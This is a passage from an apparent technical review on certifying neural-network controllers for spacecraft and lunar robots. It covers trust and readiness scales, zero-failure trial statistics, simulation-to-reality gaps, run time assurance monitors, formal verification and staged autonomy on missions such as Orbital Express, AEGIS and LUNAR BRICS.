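A more serious problem is that the trust levels can hardly show extreme overconfidence, because they reflect the conditions in which somebody has accepted the system much more than how strongly they trust it. Level 7 requires an operator to accept the system in its operational environment, so a network that has never flown cannot reach it, however much operators trust the network. It would stay at trust level 5 or 6, perhaps with a capability level of 4 or 5, and nothing would look wrong.

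Overconfidence would be easier to see if assessors reported each aspect of capability separately. The learned controller that flew the Astrobee robot on the space station looked like level 7 for context and level 5 for assurance. If the station's operators had accepted it after that flight, the gap between a trust level of 7 and an assurance level of 5 would have been a useful warning of overconfidence.

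Underconfidence is easier to see on the diagram. If operators won't use a network that has passed all its formal tests, its trust level stays low while its capability level is high. The diagram therefore shows disuse more clearly than misuse, which may suit agencies whose main complaint was slow adoption.

The reply also assumes that the two ratings are independent, but they overlap. Capability level 8 requires tests showing that operations teams sufficiently understand the autonomy's behaviour, so understandability counts towards both ratings. Operators who wrongly believe they understand the network could raise both.

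Researchers usually test calibration by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. An assessor could do the same in a docking simulator by planting faults in some approaches, then counting the sound approaches operators allow and the faulty ones they stop. Both numbers would have to be high, because the first alone would measure only operators' willingness to rely on the system.

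### Human Readiness Levels

The Human Readiness Levels, an older scale set out in the US standard ANSI/HFES 400, rate how well people and a system work together. They apply to technology in general, and the US Department of Defense has adopted them. Hobbs and colleagues studied them while designing their own scheme, and paraphrase them roughly as follows.

| Level | What the developers have done for the people who will use the system |
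|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported basic principles of human characteristics, performance and behaviour |
| 2 | Defined human-centred concepts, applications and guidelines |
| 3 | Established requirements to support human performance and interaction with the technology |
| 4 | Completed modelling, trials of parts of the task, and trade-off studies |
| 5 | Evaluated prototypes in simulations of parts of the mission |
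| 6 | Matured the design, using performance measurements and high-fidelity simulation |
| 7 | Tested the design in the operational environment with representative users, over a range of scenarios |
| 8 | Tested and approved the performance of people and system together in mission operations |
| 9 | Seen the intended users succeed across the full range of operations, with systematic monitoring of errors and accidents |

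Human needs shape the design from level 1 on the Human Readiness Level scale, whereas an operator's judgement first counts at level 5 on the trust scale. More importantly, Human Readiness Levels measure how well people perform with the system, while trust readiness levels measure what people think of it. If operators liked the docking network but regularly failed to stop its bad approaches, tests at human readiness level 7 or 8 should reveal the problem, but the trust level might still rise.

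Human Readiness Levels also have a weakness, at least as Hobbs and colleagues paraphrase them, because the criteria do not directly cover operators' willingness to use a system. Representative users in a trial will operate whatever the testers give them, but may switch it off once they have a choice. The two scales therefore complement each other fairly well, and a programme that already collects human readiness data could use it to check whether its operators' trust is deserved.

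Human readiness level 9 also requires monitoring after the system enters service, which trust level 9 does not. Operators might accept the docking network in its first year and never judge it again, even if its developers later retrained it to fly differently.

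## Evidence for moving up a level: trials, simulation and run-time safeguards

The STAR Levels set almost no numerical thresholds, so a team seeking a higher level for the docking network has to decide how much evidence is enough. Repeated trials are the easiest evidence to assess because a short calculation gives their statistical weight.

### Counting trials without a failure

If the network has probability p of failing on each approach, independently of the others, it will complete n approaches without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.003, a success rate of 99.7%, it will complete 100 approaches without a failure about 74% of the time. A hundred successes in a row are therefore weak evidence that its success rate is higher than 99.7%.

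The team can claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most p if a network failing at that rate would have had no more than a 5% chance of such a clean run:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For p = 0.003, this gives 998 trials. Engineers call the method zero-failure testing. According to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), it is well established in mechanical and electrical engineering, where a single run can be very expensive.

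If one trial fails, the team has to count every way of getting either no failures or one:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 998 | 1,580 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,400 |

Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials, and a single failure during those trials increases the number needed by more than half. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports the same pattern for self-driving cars using a more cautious Bayesian method, with each additional failure greatly increasing the number of trials needed.

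The team should also decide in advance how many failures it will allow. If it plans 998 trials, sees one failure and then carries on to 1,580, it has given the network two chances to pass. A network with a true failure rate of 0.3% would then pass about 7.6% of the time, so the confidence falls below 95%.

Flights in orbit produce far smaller numbers. The learned controller on the small satellite InnoCube met its pointing target in all seven trials, and *LeLaR* (2025) describes the work as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a failure rate as high as 35%. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports twelve experiments over about a year on another small satellite, which trained an image model on board and used it to track the Moon. Even twelve successes in twelve identical trials would be compatible with a failure rate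 as high as 22%.

### A formula from opinion surveys

Dickinson, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification*, propose a staged way to certify robots that will build structures on the Moon. They suggest 99.7% operational success as an example of a threshold, and would choose the number of trials with the standard sample-size formula for small populations. In its usual form, this is

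n₀ = z²q(1 − q)/e²

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N)

Here q is the proportion the researchers expect to find, e is the margin of error, N is the population size, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With a margin of 0.3% and the most cautious value of q, 0.5, the first line gives about 106,700. If the population is 1,000, the second line reduces this to 991.

The correction for a small population isn't justified for a robot's attempts to grasp a payload, because future attempts aren't a fixed list that the team can sample from. After watching 991 attempts, the team still doesn't know the outcome of any later one. The correction makes sense for a poll in a village of 1,000 adults, where only nine opinions remain unknown after 991 interviews.

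The margin of error also answers a different question, which is how closely the measured proportion matches the true one in either direction. An assessor mostly needs an upper limit on the failure rate. (With an expected success rate of 99.7% in place of 0.5, the first line gives about 1,280 trials, much closer to the zero-failure figure.)

Dickinson and colleagues set a minimum of ten trials per task for their planned demonstration with a robotic arm. They assume a 0.1% error in locating objects and give a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% after 10 trials, 0.2% after 100 and 0.06% after 1,000. These intervals look like the uncertainty in an average measurement, and they fit a spread of 1% better than one of 0.1%. They do not limit how often the arm will fail. Ten successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

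Ten trials would be very weak evidence that a system meets the 99.7% threshold, but they may still be a sensible choice for this mission. The arm is fixed to a lander, no astronauts are nearby, and the autonomous trials come after the main mission, so a mistake would do little harm.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula requires independent trials, a condition that is easy to violate in simulation. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues note that a trained network typically gives the same output for the same input. If nothing else in the simulation varies, running the same approach 1,000 times amounts to one trial. Conditions such as starting position, lighting and sensor noise therefore have to vary at random across the range expected in operation.

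Trials can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. Suppose a team runs 1,000 approaches over 50 sessions, and a badly calibrated camera would spoil every approach in a session. If all approaches in a session always have the same outcome, the team effectively has 50 trials, and a perfect record rules out only failure rates above about 6%.

The success rate in trials also depends on the mix of conditions. The network that succeeds in 99% of approaches in full sun and 71% in partial shadow will succeed in about 96% of its trials if nine tenths of them are in full sun. On a mission where half the approaches are in partial shadow, it will succeed in 85%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) estimates how often each class of conditions will occur in use and re-weights the test results to match. The correction depends on those estimates, and nobody has much data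 on how often a new mission will meet each kind of shadow.

Finally, the failure rate has to stay the same. Dickinson and colleagues define an environment by a set of external conditions that remain fixed, and would require recertification if, for example, a second small rover began working nearby. Earlier trials might still count in part for tasks that the second rover didn't affect. For a learned component, the network itself must also stay fixed. If a team retrains the network after 900 approaches without a failure, the team can't simply add 98 more successful approaches and claim 99.7% reliability.

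Random trials are an inefficient way to study rare conditions, such as an awkward shadow that falls on the port in one approach in 1,000. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes methods that sample difficult cases more often and then give those cases less weight in the estimate. A team could put the shadow in half its simulated approaches and give each of those results a weight of 1/500.

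Other methods search directly for failures. The team behind the Sun-avoiding satellite applied one of these, adaptive stress testing, to its network in the simplest simulation. Such a search is good for finding weaknesses, but the number of failures it finds is not a failure rate, because the search deliberately targets failures.

### From simulation to orbit

Simulation is the only affordable source of thousands of trials, but under the STAR Levels a team should move away from it gradually. Hobbs and colleagues recommend live-virtual-constructive testing, a sequence borrowed from drone testing. A constructive spacecraft exists only in a computer, a virtual one is a physical stand-in on the ground, and a live one is a real spacecraft in orbit.

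| Stage | Chaser | Target | What the team can newly observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Constructive | Constructive | Whether the idea works, over very many approaches |
| Ground surrogates | Virtual | Virtual | Effects of real motion, delays and sensor noise |
| Mixed test | Live | Constructive or virtual | How the real chaser manoeuvres in orbit |
| Offset test | Live | Live, at a safe distance | How two real spacecraft respond to each other |
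| Close operation | Live | Live, nearby | Real views of the target and, when docking, contact |

In the offset test, two spacecraft might be 50 kilometres apart while their software treats the distance as one kilometre. A mistake that would otherwise cause a collision then only produces a bad entry in the log. The test works well for a network that steers by position data, but one that steers by camera would again need artificial images.

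For the second stage, the US Air Force's STARS programme built a laboratory where small drones stand in for satellites. Software makes each drone follow the path a satellite would take in orbit, scaled down to fit the room. According to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, the team first fed recorded simulation data to an inspection controller, then closed the loop by giving it measurements from the flying drones. In the closed loop, the controller stayed on task and within its safety constraints.

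Such a test is harsher than space in one respect, because scaling magnifies errors. If a metre in the laboratory represents a kilometre in orbit, a drone that drifts by one centimetre produces a simulated error of ten metres. A controller that copes with this has shown that it tolerates noise, but one that fails might still have worked in space, so passing a surrogate test can be more informative than failing it.

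The STARS team also ran its networks and most versions of its safety software on spacecraft-type processors. The longest computation it observed took well under two milliseconds, fast enough for a controller that issues ten commands a second. This is evidence of meeting the computing criteria at capability level 5, but it doesn't show that the commands are good.

### The gap between simulation and reality

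A million successful approaches in a simulator would rule out failure rates above about three in a million, but only in that simulator.

Dickinson and colleagues distinguish gaps in observation from gaps in action. An observation gap occurs when simulated sensors are too perfect or have the wrong resolution. An action gap occurs when the simulation oversimplifies what happens after a command, for example by leaving out the delay before a motor responds. An action gap caused the Sun-avoiding satellite's overly frequent commands.

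The ten processor tests provide very little statistical evidence, but they exposed this fault because they included a real element that the simulation lacked. One test can be enough to expose a fault of this kind. Adding up the trials from every stage and quoting a single total would therefore be a mistake.

The flight then let the team check the simulators. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues report that the simulated and actual pointing directions usually differed by less than five degrees, with the largest differences while the satellite was settling after a big turn. They made the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, because nobody could know these precisely in advance. This is a fair test of the simulated physics, but an easier one than predicting the directions before launch.

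A team can also narrow the gap by adjusting the simulator until it reproduces real measurements. Dickinson and colleagues recommend this for lunar soil, whose behaviour is hard to model from first principles. Alternatively, the team can leave the simulator unchanged and correct for its errors statistically. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this for robots that handle objects, by combining many simulated trials with a few real ones.

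Suppose the team applies the method to docking, and the network succeeds in 97% of 10,000 simulated approaches. The team also makes 50 real approaches and recreates each in the simulator. Of the real approaches, 45 succeed, but the simulator predicts 48, so it overestimates the success rate by six points. The corrected estimate is 97% minus 6 percentage points, or 91%.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. The thousands of simulated trials can make the interval much narrower than 50 real trials alone would, but only if the simulator tends to predict which real approaches will fail. Otherwise they add almost nothing. With seven real trials, it would be hard to tell whether a mission's simulator does this.

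### How run time assurance works

No affordable set of trials can show that a dangerous failure is extremely rare, so teams often add run time assurance. On a spacecraft, this puts a monitor between the neural network and the thrusters. The Air Force Research Laboratory's fact sheet, *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS)*, compares the monitor to a safety filter.

At each step, the network receives the spacecraft's state, x, and proposes a command, u_des. The monitor checks whether that command would break a safety rule, then passes on u_act, which is either the original command or a safer replacement. The spacecraft moves, its sensors measure the new state, and the cycle repeats.

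The simplest monitor switches to a backup controller, whose command is u_b:

u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in the safe set

u_act = u_b otherwise

An optimisation filter looks for the smallest change that makes the command safe. Engineers write each safety rule as a function h(x) that is zero or more when the spacecraft obeys the rule. The filter then solves

minimise ‖u_des − u‖² over all available commands u

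subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0 for every rule

The term dh/dt is the rate at which the safety margin changes under the command u, and α is an increasing function that is zero when the margin is zero. The inequality allows the margin to shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all when it is zero.

A speed limit shows the difference. In a simulated docking task, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used a limit that falls as the chaser gets closer:

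speed limit = 0.2 m/s + 2n × distance

With their value of n (0.001027 per second), the limit at 100 metres is about 0.405 m/s. Suppose the chaser is heading straight for the target at 0.400 m/s and the network commands it to accelerate at 0.05 m/s². One second later it would be travelling at 0.45 m/s, above the limit.

A switching monitor would discard the command. If its backup controller brakes at 0.08 m/s², the chaser slows to 0.32 m/s. The optimisation filter starts from the current margin, 0.0054 m/s. With α(h) set to half of h, the largest acceleration it allows is

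0.5 × 0.0054 − 0.00205 × 0.400 ≈ 0.0019 m/s²

The second term is there because the limit itself drops as the chaser approaches. The chaser therefore ends the second at about 0.402 m/s, still just legal and still on course. (The example leaves out the effects of orbital motion, which a real filter would have to include.)

Checking one second ahead is not always enough. A chaser one metre from an obstacle and moving towards it at 0.5 m/s won't hit it in the next second. But braking at 0.08 m/s², it needs about 1.6 metres to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable. The safe set must therefore include only states from which some sequence of commands keeps the spacecraft safe. Engineers can define that set in advance with a formula, or have the monitor simulate the backup controller some way into the future and check that the spacecraft stays safe.

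Real monitors enforce many rules at once. The STARS team worked with fourteen rules, including ones for separation, speed, temperature, battery charge and keeping sensitive instruments away from the Sun. It used an optimisation filter for most and a switching monitor for those that did not fit the filter's mathematics, such as a cap on total fuel.

### What the monitor has to prove

Run time assurance changes what a team must show about the network. Suppose a mission can tolerate a collision in one approach in a million, but a failed docking in one in twenty, because the chaser can try again. Without a monitor, the team would need about three million approaches without a collision to support the collision figure. If the team can show by other means that the monitor prevents collisions, the network needs only 59 successful dockings in a row to support the docking figure.

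Engineers often already know how to analyse these safeguards, because a speed limit is a short formula and a backup controller can be an ordinary program. The monitor's safety argument also doesn't depend on how the network reached its decision, so in principle the team can retrain the network without redoing it. This may be the best practical way to handle monthly updates, though the team would still have to check how well each new version docks.

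However, the argument depends on how well the rules cover the hazards. A monitor that perfectly enforces the speed limit will still let the chaser drift slowly into the target's solar panel if no rule prohibits it. The STARS team derived its rules from a hazard analysis and found that their precise interpretation varied with the monitor's design and the task.

The programme's prototype interface also lets operators change limits, rank rules or turn them off, which is useful because missions differ. But a test with one set of limits doesn't justify operation with another, so the evidence should record the settings as well as the version of the network.

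Bad measurements are harder to guard against. In the speed example, the margin was about 0.005 m/s. If the navigation system underestimates the chaser's speed by 0.01 m/s, the chaser is already over the limit and the monitor detects no violation. The STARS programme developed filters that tolerate disturbances up to a stated size, which helps as long as the real errors stay within that size.

Shared sensors can also make the network's and the monitor's failures dependent, in which case their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. If the network issues a dangerous command in one approach in 100, and the monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000, the combined rate is one accident in 100,000 approaches only if the failures are independent. A wrong distance reading could cause both the network to command too fast an approach and the monitor to allow it.

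Some situations have no safe fallback. Many spacecraft respond to faults by entering a safe mode, in which they turn their solar panels to the Sun and wait for instructions. For a chaser spacecraft drifting towards its target, waiting may be the worst choice. One of the STARS rules therefore requires that the spacecraft's natural motion avoid a collision even if it loses all thrust. The spacecraft can also retreat to a looping path around the target that needs no fuel to maintain.

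The monitor's position in the control system matters too. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues explain that a monitor that can change only waypoints, the intermediate directions or positions the spacecraft should reach, cannot directly enforce limits on velocity or torque. It also tends to intervene unnecessarily. Run time assurance can therefore provide quite different degrees of protection, but the capability scale states only that a level 7 system "may be wrapped" in it, without distinguishing between them.

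### Networks that come to depend on the safeguard

Engineers can also use the monitor while training a network, so that the network never practises a dangerous manoeuvre. To test how this affects the network, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents on docking and on balancing a pendulum, varying the type of monitor, the learning algorithm and whether agents lost reward when the monitor intervened. They then tested the trained agents with the monitor on and off.

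Their results for docking with one learning algorithm and one type of switching monitor include the following.

| Task | Cost of an intervention in training | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | None | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Small penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | None | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Small penalty | 89% | 92% |

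In the first row, the agents had mostly learned to dock with the monitor's help. If the monitor always brakes in time and the agent receives no penalty, training does not discourage the agent from braking too late. According to the STARS programme's summary of the study, agents come to depend on the monitor unless the reward reinforces safe behaviour, for example by penalising each intervention.

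The results in the table are more mixed than that summary. A penalty seems to have solved the problem in three dimensions, but in two dimensions success still dropped from 73% to 46% when the monitor was off. Hamilton and colleagues trained ten agents for each combination, changing only the random numbers used in training, and some came to depend on the monitor while others did not. A team therefore has to test the particular network it means to fly, because the training method alone doesn't determine whether a network will depend on the monitor.

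Training without a monitor and penalising violations directly was the most reliable approach overall. This is acceptable in simulation, where a crash does no damage. For training on real hardware, Hamilton and colleagues recommend keeping the monitor and penalising the system whenever the monitor intervenes.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) is more favourable to training with a safeguard. Its agents learned to control three standard test systems, including a simulated quadrotor, while updating their commands as rarely as possible. Removing the monitor and its penalty from training shortened the average time between updates on all three, from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds for the quadrotor. Because the researchers removed both together, the result doesn't show which one helped. It is also consistent with Hamilton and colleagues' finding, because an agent can perform better with a safeguard by relying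 on it.

Dependence on the monitor need not rule a system out if the monitor will always be present, but it removes the second layer of protection that the monitor was supposed to add. An assessor should ask for results with the monitor on and off, and for the number of interventions per approach. Lu and colleagues similarly argue that, across the wider field, the performance of a system combining a learned controller with conventional parts should be attributed to the whole system. If a network succeeds 92% of the time with the monitor but only 34% without it, the 92% figure is a poor reason to raise the network's level.

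### Proving that a network is safe

Formal verification would avoid much of this by proving a property for every state in a region, including states that no trial visited. The STARS team worked with researchers at Stanford on a network that controls docking in two dimensions. They wanted to prove that the chaser always docks eventually (a liveness property) and never arrives too fast (a safety property).

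*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) explains why the obvious way to verify a docking controller was unpromising. That method links copies of the network, one for each step of the approach, and uses a program to check every possible path through them. In 4,000 trials of each network design, docking took an average of at least 50 steps, so the program would have had to handle at least 50 linked copies. Even small networks learned to dock reliably in these trials, but larger networks still did not reliably stay safe.

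The researchers turned to Lyapunov barrier certificates, which assign a number to every state, like a height on a landscape. If the number falls at every step, the chaser must keep moving downhill towards the dock. If every unsafe state lies above any height the chaser reaches, it can't enter one. The researchers trained a second network to supply the heights. A checker then had to confirm the conditions for one step at a time, which is far easier than following a whole approach.

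According to *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), certificates could guarantee both properties. A second method, k-induction, proves a property for a docking approach of any length by checking a fixed number of consecutive steps. It guaranteed docking when the researchers had also trained the network to be easy to verify. A third method, reachability analysis, tries to enclose every state the chaser could reach, but it produced no formal guarantee.

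This was an achievement, but on a small problem. The chaser's state consisted of two positions and two velocities, and its motion followed simple equations. The STARS programme itself says the work shows the limits of current methods, and in 2026 Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues still considered formal verification impractical for complex spacecraft control. A proof also applies to the equations, so it does not close the gap between simulation and reality. The spacecraft may still crash if its real thrusters are weaker than the modelled ones.

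### Watching for trouble in service

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues add a watchdog to the monitor. Run time assurance reacts to a command that would break a rule, whereas the watchdog estimates whether the network is about to perform badly. The watchdog is a statistical model that links activity inside the network to the network's later performance. The team fitted it to simulated data and then applied it to flight data from the Sun-avoiding satellite.

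About 1,250 seconds into the test, the satellite stopped pointing within 30 degrees of its assigned direction because it was correctly turning away from the Sun. The performance predicted by the watchdog had begun to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier. That would be a useful warning for an operator, but it comes from one event, and the model had seen that kind of event in simulation. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues left the detailed results for their run time assurance to a later paper.

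Such tools will matter more if networks keep learning in space. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues expect engineers to start by training a network on the ground and flying it unchanged, then to send periodic updates, and perhaps eventually to let the spacecraft train its own controller. The satellite in *Learning in Orbit* has already trained an image model on board. A controller that did the same would no longer be the version its developers had tested, and they would have little time to run another thousand trials before it issued its next command.

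## Staged trust in space missions

Operators of space missions can rarely run a thousand trials before they let software act alone. Orbital Express, a US demonstration of satellite servicing, lasted from March to July 2007. Early in the mission, the flight system stopped for approval after every command. The operators gradually removed these approvals, and in the final exercise two spacecraft separated, met again and transferred propellant and a battery without anyone on the ground approving a step.

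Dickinson and colleagues describe the mission in *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification*, along with cases from Mars and the International Space Station, and base their own staged method for the Moon partly on them. Co-authors Raymond Francis and Laura Lucier led earlier papers on the Mars rovers' targeting software and the station's automation, and two others work for MDA Space, which supplied the robotic arm for Orbital Express. Their accounts are well informed, but they are mostly success stories from people close to the projects.

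### Orbital Express

The servicing satellite, ASTRO, carried the arm, and a second satellite, NextSat, stood in for a customer's satellite. ASTRO stopped at each approval point, which the engineers called an "authority to proceed", until the ground operators told it to continue. The team defined four levels of autonomy by how many of these points remained.

| Level | Ground approval | Examples |
|---|---|---|
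| 1 | Between all scripted commands | The first coupler mating, and the first propellant and battery transfers |
| 2 | At fewer points | Transfers in scenario 1 |
| 3 | At fewer points still | Transfers in scenarios 2 and 7 |
| 4 | None; ground staff only watched | A fly-around and a capture in scenario 5; all of scenario 8 |

Before the arm grappled anything, the team had it approach NextSat and stop short, and compared the telemetry with simulations. On the way to full autonomy, the mission included seven battery transfers and seven camera-guided arm operations, two of which captured a free-flying satellite.

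Seven runs would be thin evidence if the operators had only counted successes, but they also compared each run with the simulation. If the arm had reached its target by an unexpected path, the comparison would have revealed a problem that a count of successes would have missed.

The operators may not have removed approvals gradually for every task. In the four scenarios that Dickinson and colleagues tabulate, the propellant and battery transfers rise from level 1 to level 4 one step at a time, but undocking, approach, station-keeping and fly-around appear only at level 4. The missing steps may have taken place in scenarios outside the table. A battery transfer is also easier to pause between commands than a spacecraft in motion. The evidence for gradual removal is therefore weakest for flying tasks, which are the ones a docking network would perform.

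An earlier mission, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART), was meant to show in 2005 that a pre-programmed spacecraft could meet a passive satellite unaided. According to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, the spacecraft suffered a series of faults and collided with its target. The two missions differed in too many ways for this to prove that approval points prevent collisions. But Dickinson and colleagues' case studies do not include DART, and it is hard to tell from successes alone which features of those missions mattered.

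### AEGIS and the Mars rovers

Operators usually send commands to a Mars rover once every one to three days, so after a drive the rover may wait at its new location until scientists have seen its pictures and chosen something to study. The AEGIS software uses this time to find rocks in an image, select targets that match the scientists' criteria and point an instrument at them.

NASA first sent the AEGIS software to the Opportunity rover in December 2009, almost six years after landing, when the main mission was over and the team could accept more risk. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the team let the software do more and more of the planning for an observation before allowing it to make one. This let operators check its choices before a bad one could have consequences. Software that only plans can still interfere with other processes or corrupt data, but ordinary software engineering can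 deal with most of that risk.

The Curiosity rover, which has used AEGIS routinely since May 2016, presented a new hazard because its ChemCam instrument fires a laser that can vaporise the surface of rock, and much of the rover is in the instrument's line of sight from the mast. The existing procedures assumed that people on Earth had checked every target. That assumption no longer held with AEGIS, so its developers gave it an internal check that excluded unsafe targets. They also kept the older system-level checks running and adapted the operators' procedures so that the team could show each automatic observation would be safe.

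Keeping the old checks probably helped a lot in winning acceptance, because the mission team already trusted them and they did not depend on AEGIS working properly. AEGIS also handled at least one real fault well. When a problem with the mast left the camera pointing at the sky, the software found no rocks and stopped without aiming or firing the laser.

The software's success on Opportunity reassured the engineers, but most of the ChemCam team had not worked on that mission, and the earlier version had aimed a camera rather than a laser. The developers had to convince the ChemCam team separately with analysis, tests and procedural controls. A good record with one Mars team did not automatically carry over to another, which supports the trust scale's distinction between acceptance by one operator and acceptance by a whole community.

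Because AEGIS has limited authority, its users may not need to understand everything about how it works. On the newer Perseverance rover, the team that uses it consists mostly of geologists, geochemists and instrument engineers. They could adjust many settings but in practice rely on a few default profiles prepared by specialists. They presumably understand why the software chose a given rock without knowing how it found the rock's edges.

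The trust scale leaves out the scientists who use the results. Hobbs and colleagues mention an earlier analysis that included a mission's science team and the wider scientific community among the people who must trust its autonomy. If AEGIS favoured one type of rock, the operators might be satisfied even though the geological survey was skewed.

Other rover software gained acceptance by different routes. Perseverance has an onboard planner that decides when to run each activity and reschedules when one takes longer than expected. Operators had used a ground tool with the same scheduling logic since landing, so they were familiar with its decisions before the rover began making them. The driving software, Autonav, handled 88% of Perseverance's driving in the first year, but people still choose the destination and mark areas it must avoid. On Curiosity, a separate safeguard checks the rover's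 state eight times a second during a drive and stops it if, for example, it tilts too far. (A rover can usually stop safely, which a spacecraft approaching another often cannot.)

### Approval requests on the space station

Between 2009 and 2019, the number of days on which ground controllers operated robots outside the International Space Station rose by 70%, and the number of commands they sent rose by more than 600%. This growth led NASA's robotics team to automate much of the planning, which took far longer than the operations themselves.

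The Automated Robotics Mission Designer is a ground-based planning tool. A planner enters a sequence such as "release this, move there, pick that up", and the tool produces collision-free paths and the command scripts for them. It paid for itself within 18 months. As the team grew more confident in the tool, they checked its output less thoroughly.

That was a reasonable response to a good record, but it carries a risk. Dickinson and colleagues report that the tool's remaining errors are few but often subtle, and that only experts in the robots and mission planning can find them. It is still an open question whether new staff should learn to plan by hand before using the tool. If they don't, the team could gradually lose the people who can find its errors.

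A second system, the Mobile Servicing System Application Computer (MAC), runs on the station and can carry out operations as well as plan them. The Canadian Space Agency and MDA Space developed it mainly to gain experience with autonomy before human missions to the Moon and Mars. They demonstrated it in 2022 and 2023, and controllers now use it for repetitive jobs such as powering up the robots. Because it runs on board, NASA treats its scripts as flight software, and certified controllers must test them in a detailed simulator. This reduces the risk but adds labour and delays.

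MAC must also frequently request authority to proceed. Dickinson and colleagues warn that this safeguard has unintentionally made complacency more likely. Someone approving a routine step in a power-up has little reason to study it closely. MAC's layers of software and scripts add to the problem because they can make it hard for users to tell when and how to intervene after a failure.

The warning is plausible and fits the laboratory finding that people miss many failures when they monitor reliable automation alongside other work. But Dickinson and colleagues do not report how often controllers approved a step they should have stopped. For their own method, they recommend thorough training so that operators can assess each plan properly. Training should help people recognise a bad plan but may do less to keep them attentive, since experienced pilots missed failures too. Mission teams would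 address inattention more directly by asking for approval only where an error would matter, and by occasionally inserting a faulty plan in a simulator to see who notices.

### Four phases on the Moon

Dickinson and colleagues' method is for robots that will build and maintain a lunar base. It uses the aviation terms "pilot in command" and "second in command" for the human and the autonomy, which swap roles halfway through.

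| Phase | In command | Role of the other | Readiness level | Trust level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: construction and ground testing | Not applicable | Not applicable | None given | 4 |
| I: remote operation | Human on Earth | Autonomy warns, suggests plans and collects data | 6–8 | 1–4 |
| II: supervised autonomy | Autonomy | Human approves plans and can stop the system | 6–8 | 5–6 |
| III: full autonomy | Autonomy | Human monitors periodically | 7–8 | 7–8 |

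A system certified in many environments would reach level 9 on both scales.

Phase 0 covers the hardware as well as the algorithms, because good software can't make up for a sensor that nobody has characterised. The team tests the algorithms in simulators and on physical mock-ups, where it can include situations that would damage real equipment. It also agrees with stakeholders on which risks are acceptable and which results will end each phase.

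In phase I, an operator works through increasingly complicated tasks by remote control, which shows how the hardware behaves on the Moon before any autonomy controls it. Meanwhile, the autonomy can look for anomalies, suggest movements and learn from new data. In a technique called teach and repeat, a rover records what its sensors detect along a route so that it can later follow it by itself. However, the operator's runs will contain few failures, so the team would probably have to create examples of them artificially.

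Phase II repeats the same tasks at the same site under autonomous control. This design is sensible because, if results get worse, the team can look first at the switch to autonomy. The autonomous system sends its plans to Earth for approval, and the team considers removing approvals case by case as trust grows, much as on Orbital Express.

Dickinson and colleagues allow periodic software updates in phase I, but the software should be stable by phase II, when a change to the autonomy algorithms would require recertification. A learned component would therefore have to finish training on lunar data before phase II began.

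### The task test plan

The trials follow a task test plan that lists every task the system must perform. Atomic tasks involve one simple action. Compound tasks combine several actions or parts of the system, and operational-logic tasks require the system to decide what to do next. For a robotic arm, the atomic tasks might be to locate a grapple fixture, move to it, grip it, move the payload and release it. Performing all five in order is a compound task, and recovering from a missed grip is an operational-logic task.

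Testing the whole sequence matters because small failure rates add up. If each of the five tasks succeeds 99.7% of the time and the failures are independent, the sequence succeeds only about 98.5% of the time. For the sequence to reach 99.7%, each task would have to succeed about 99.94% of the time. Dickinson and colleagues therefore want stakeholders to set requirements for the complete system as well as its parts.

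The plan also has to include recovery from failures. In one of their examples, a grip succeeds 90% of the time, so the team must decide what happens in the other 10%. A second attempt would raise the success rate to 99% if the two attempts were independent. It would help much less if glare had caused the first miss, because the glare would still be there.

Each operational phase of their planned demonstration ends once the team has completed the required number of trials, compared the results with the previous phase, and listed any unexpected behaviour and changes to the algorithms. Simulations provide the benchmark for the human operator in phase I, the operator's results for the autonomy in phase II, and the phase II results for phase III. The team therefore always has an expected result to compare with the actual one, which the STAR capability scale does not explicitly require.

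### Following the arm through the phases

The demonstration, LUNAR BRICS, will use a robotic arm on a stationary lander to fill bags with lunar soil (regolith) and move them. The bags would be building material for later structures.

In phase 0, the team plans to build a simulated worksite and adjust it to match measurements from a physical test arm. The team intends to use the simulations to find efficient ways to work, identify which faults need testing and predict how well each task will go. Dickinson and colleagues had not yet built this calibrated simulation when they wrote in December 2025.

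The main mission also serves as phase I. Operators on Earth will control the arm, or send it prepared sequences of commands, with a delay of two to three seconds. They will dig, dump soil and pick up filled bags, and compare their success with the predictions. Moving the arm to a set position is part of several jobs, so it will be tried more often than most tasks.

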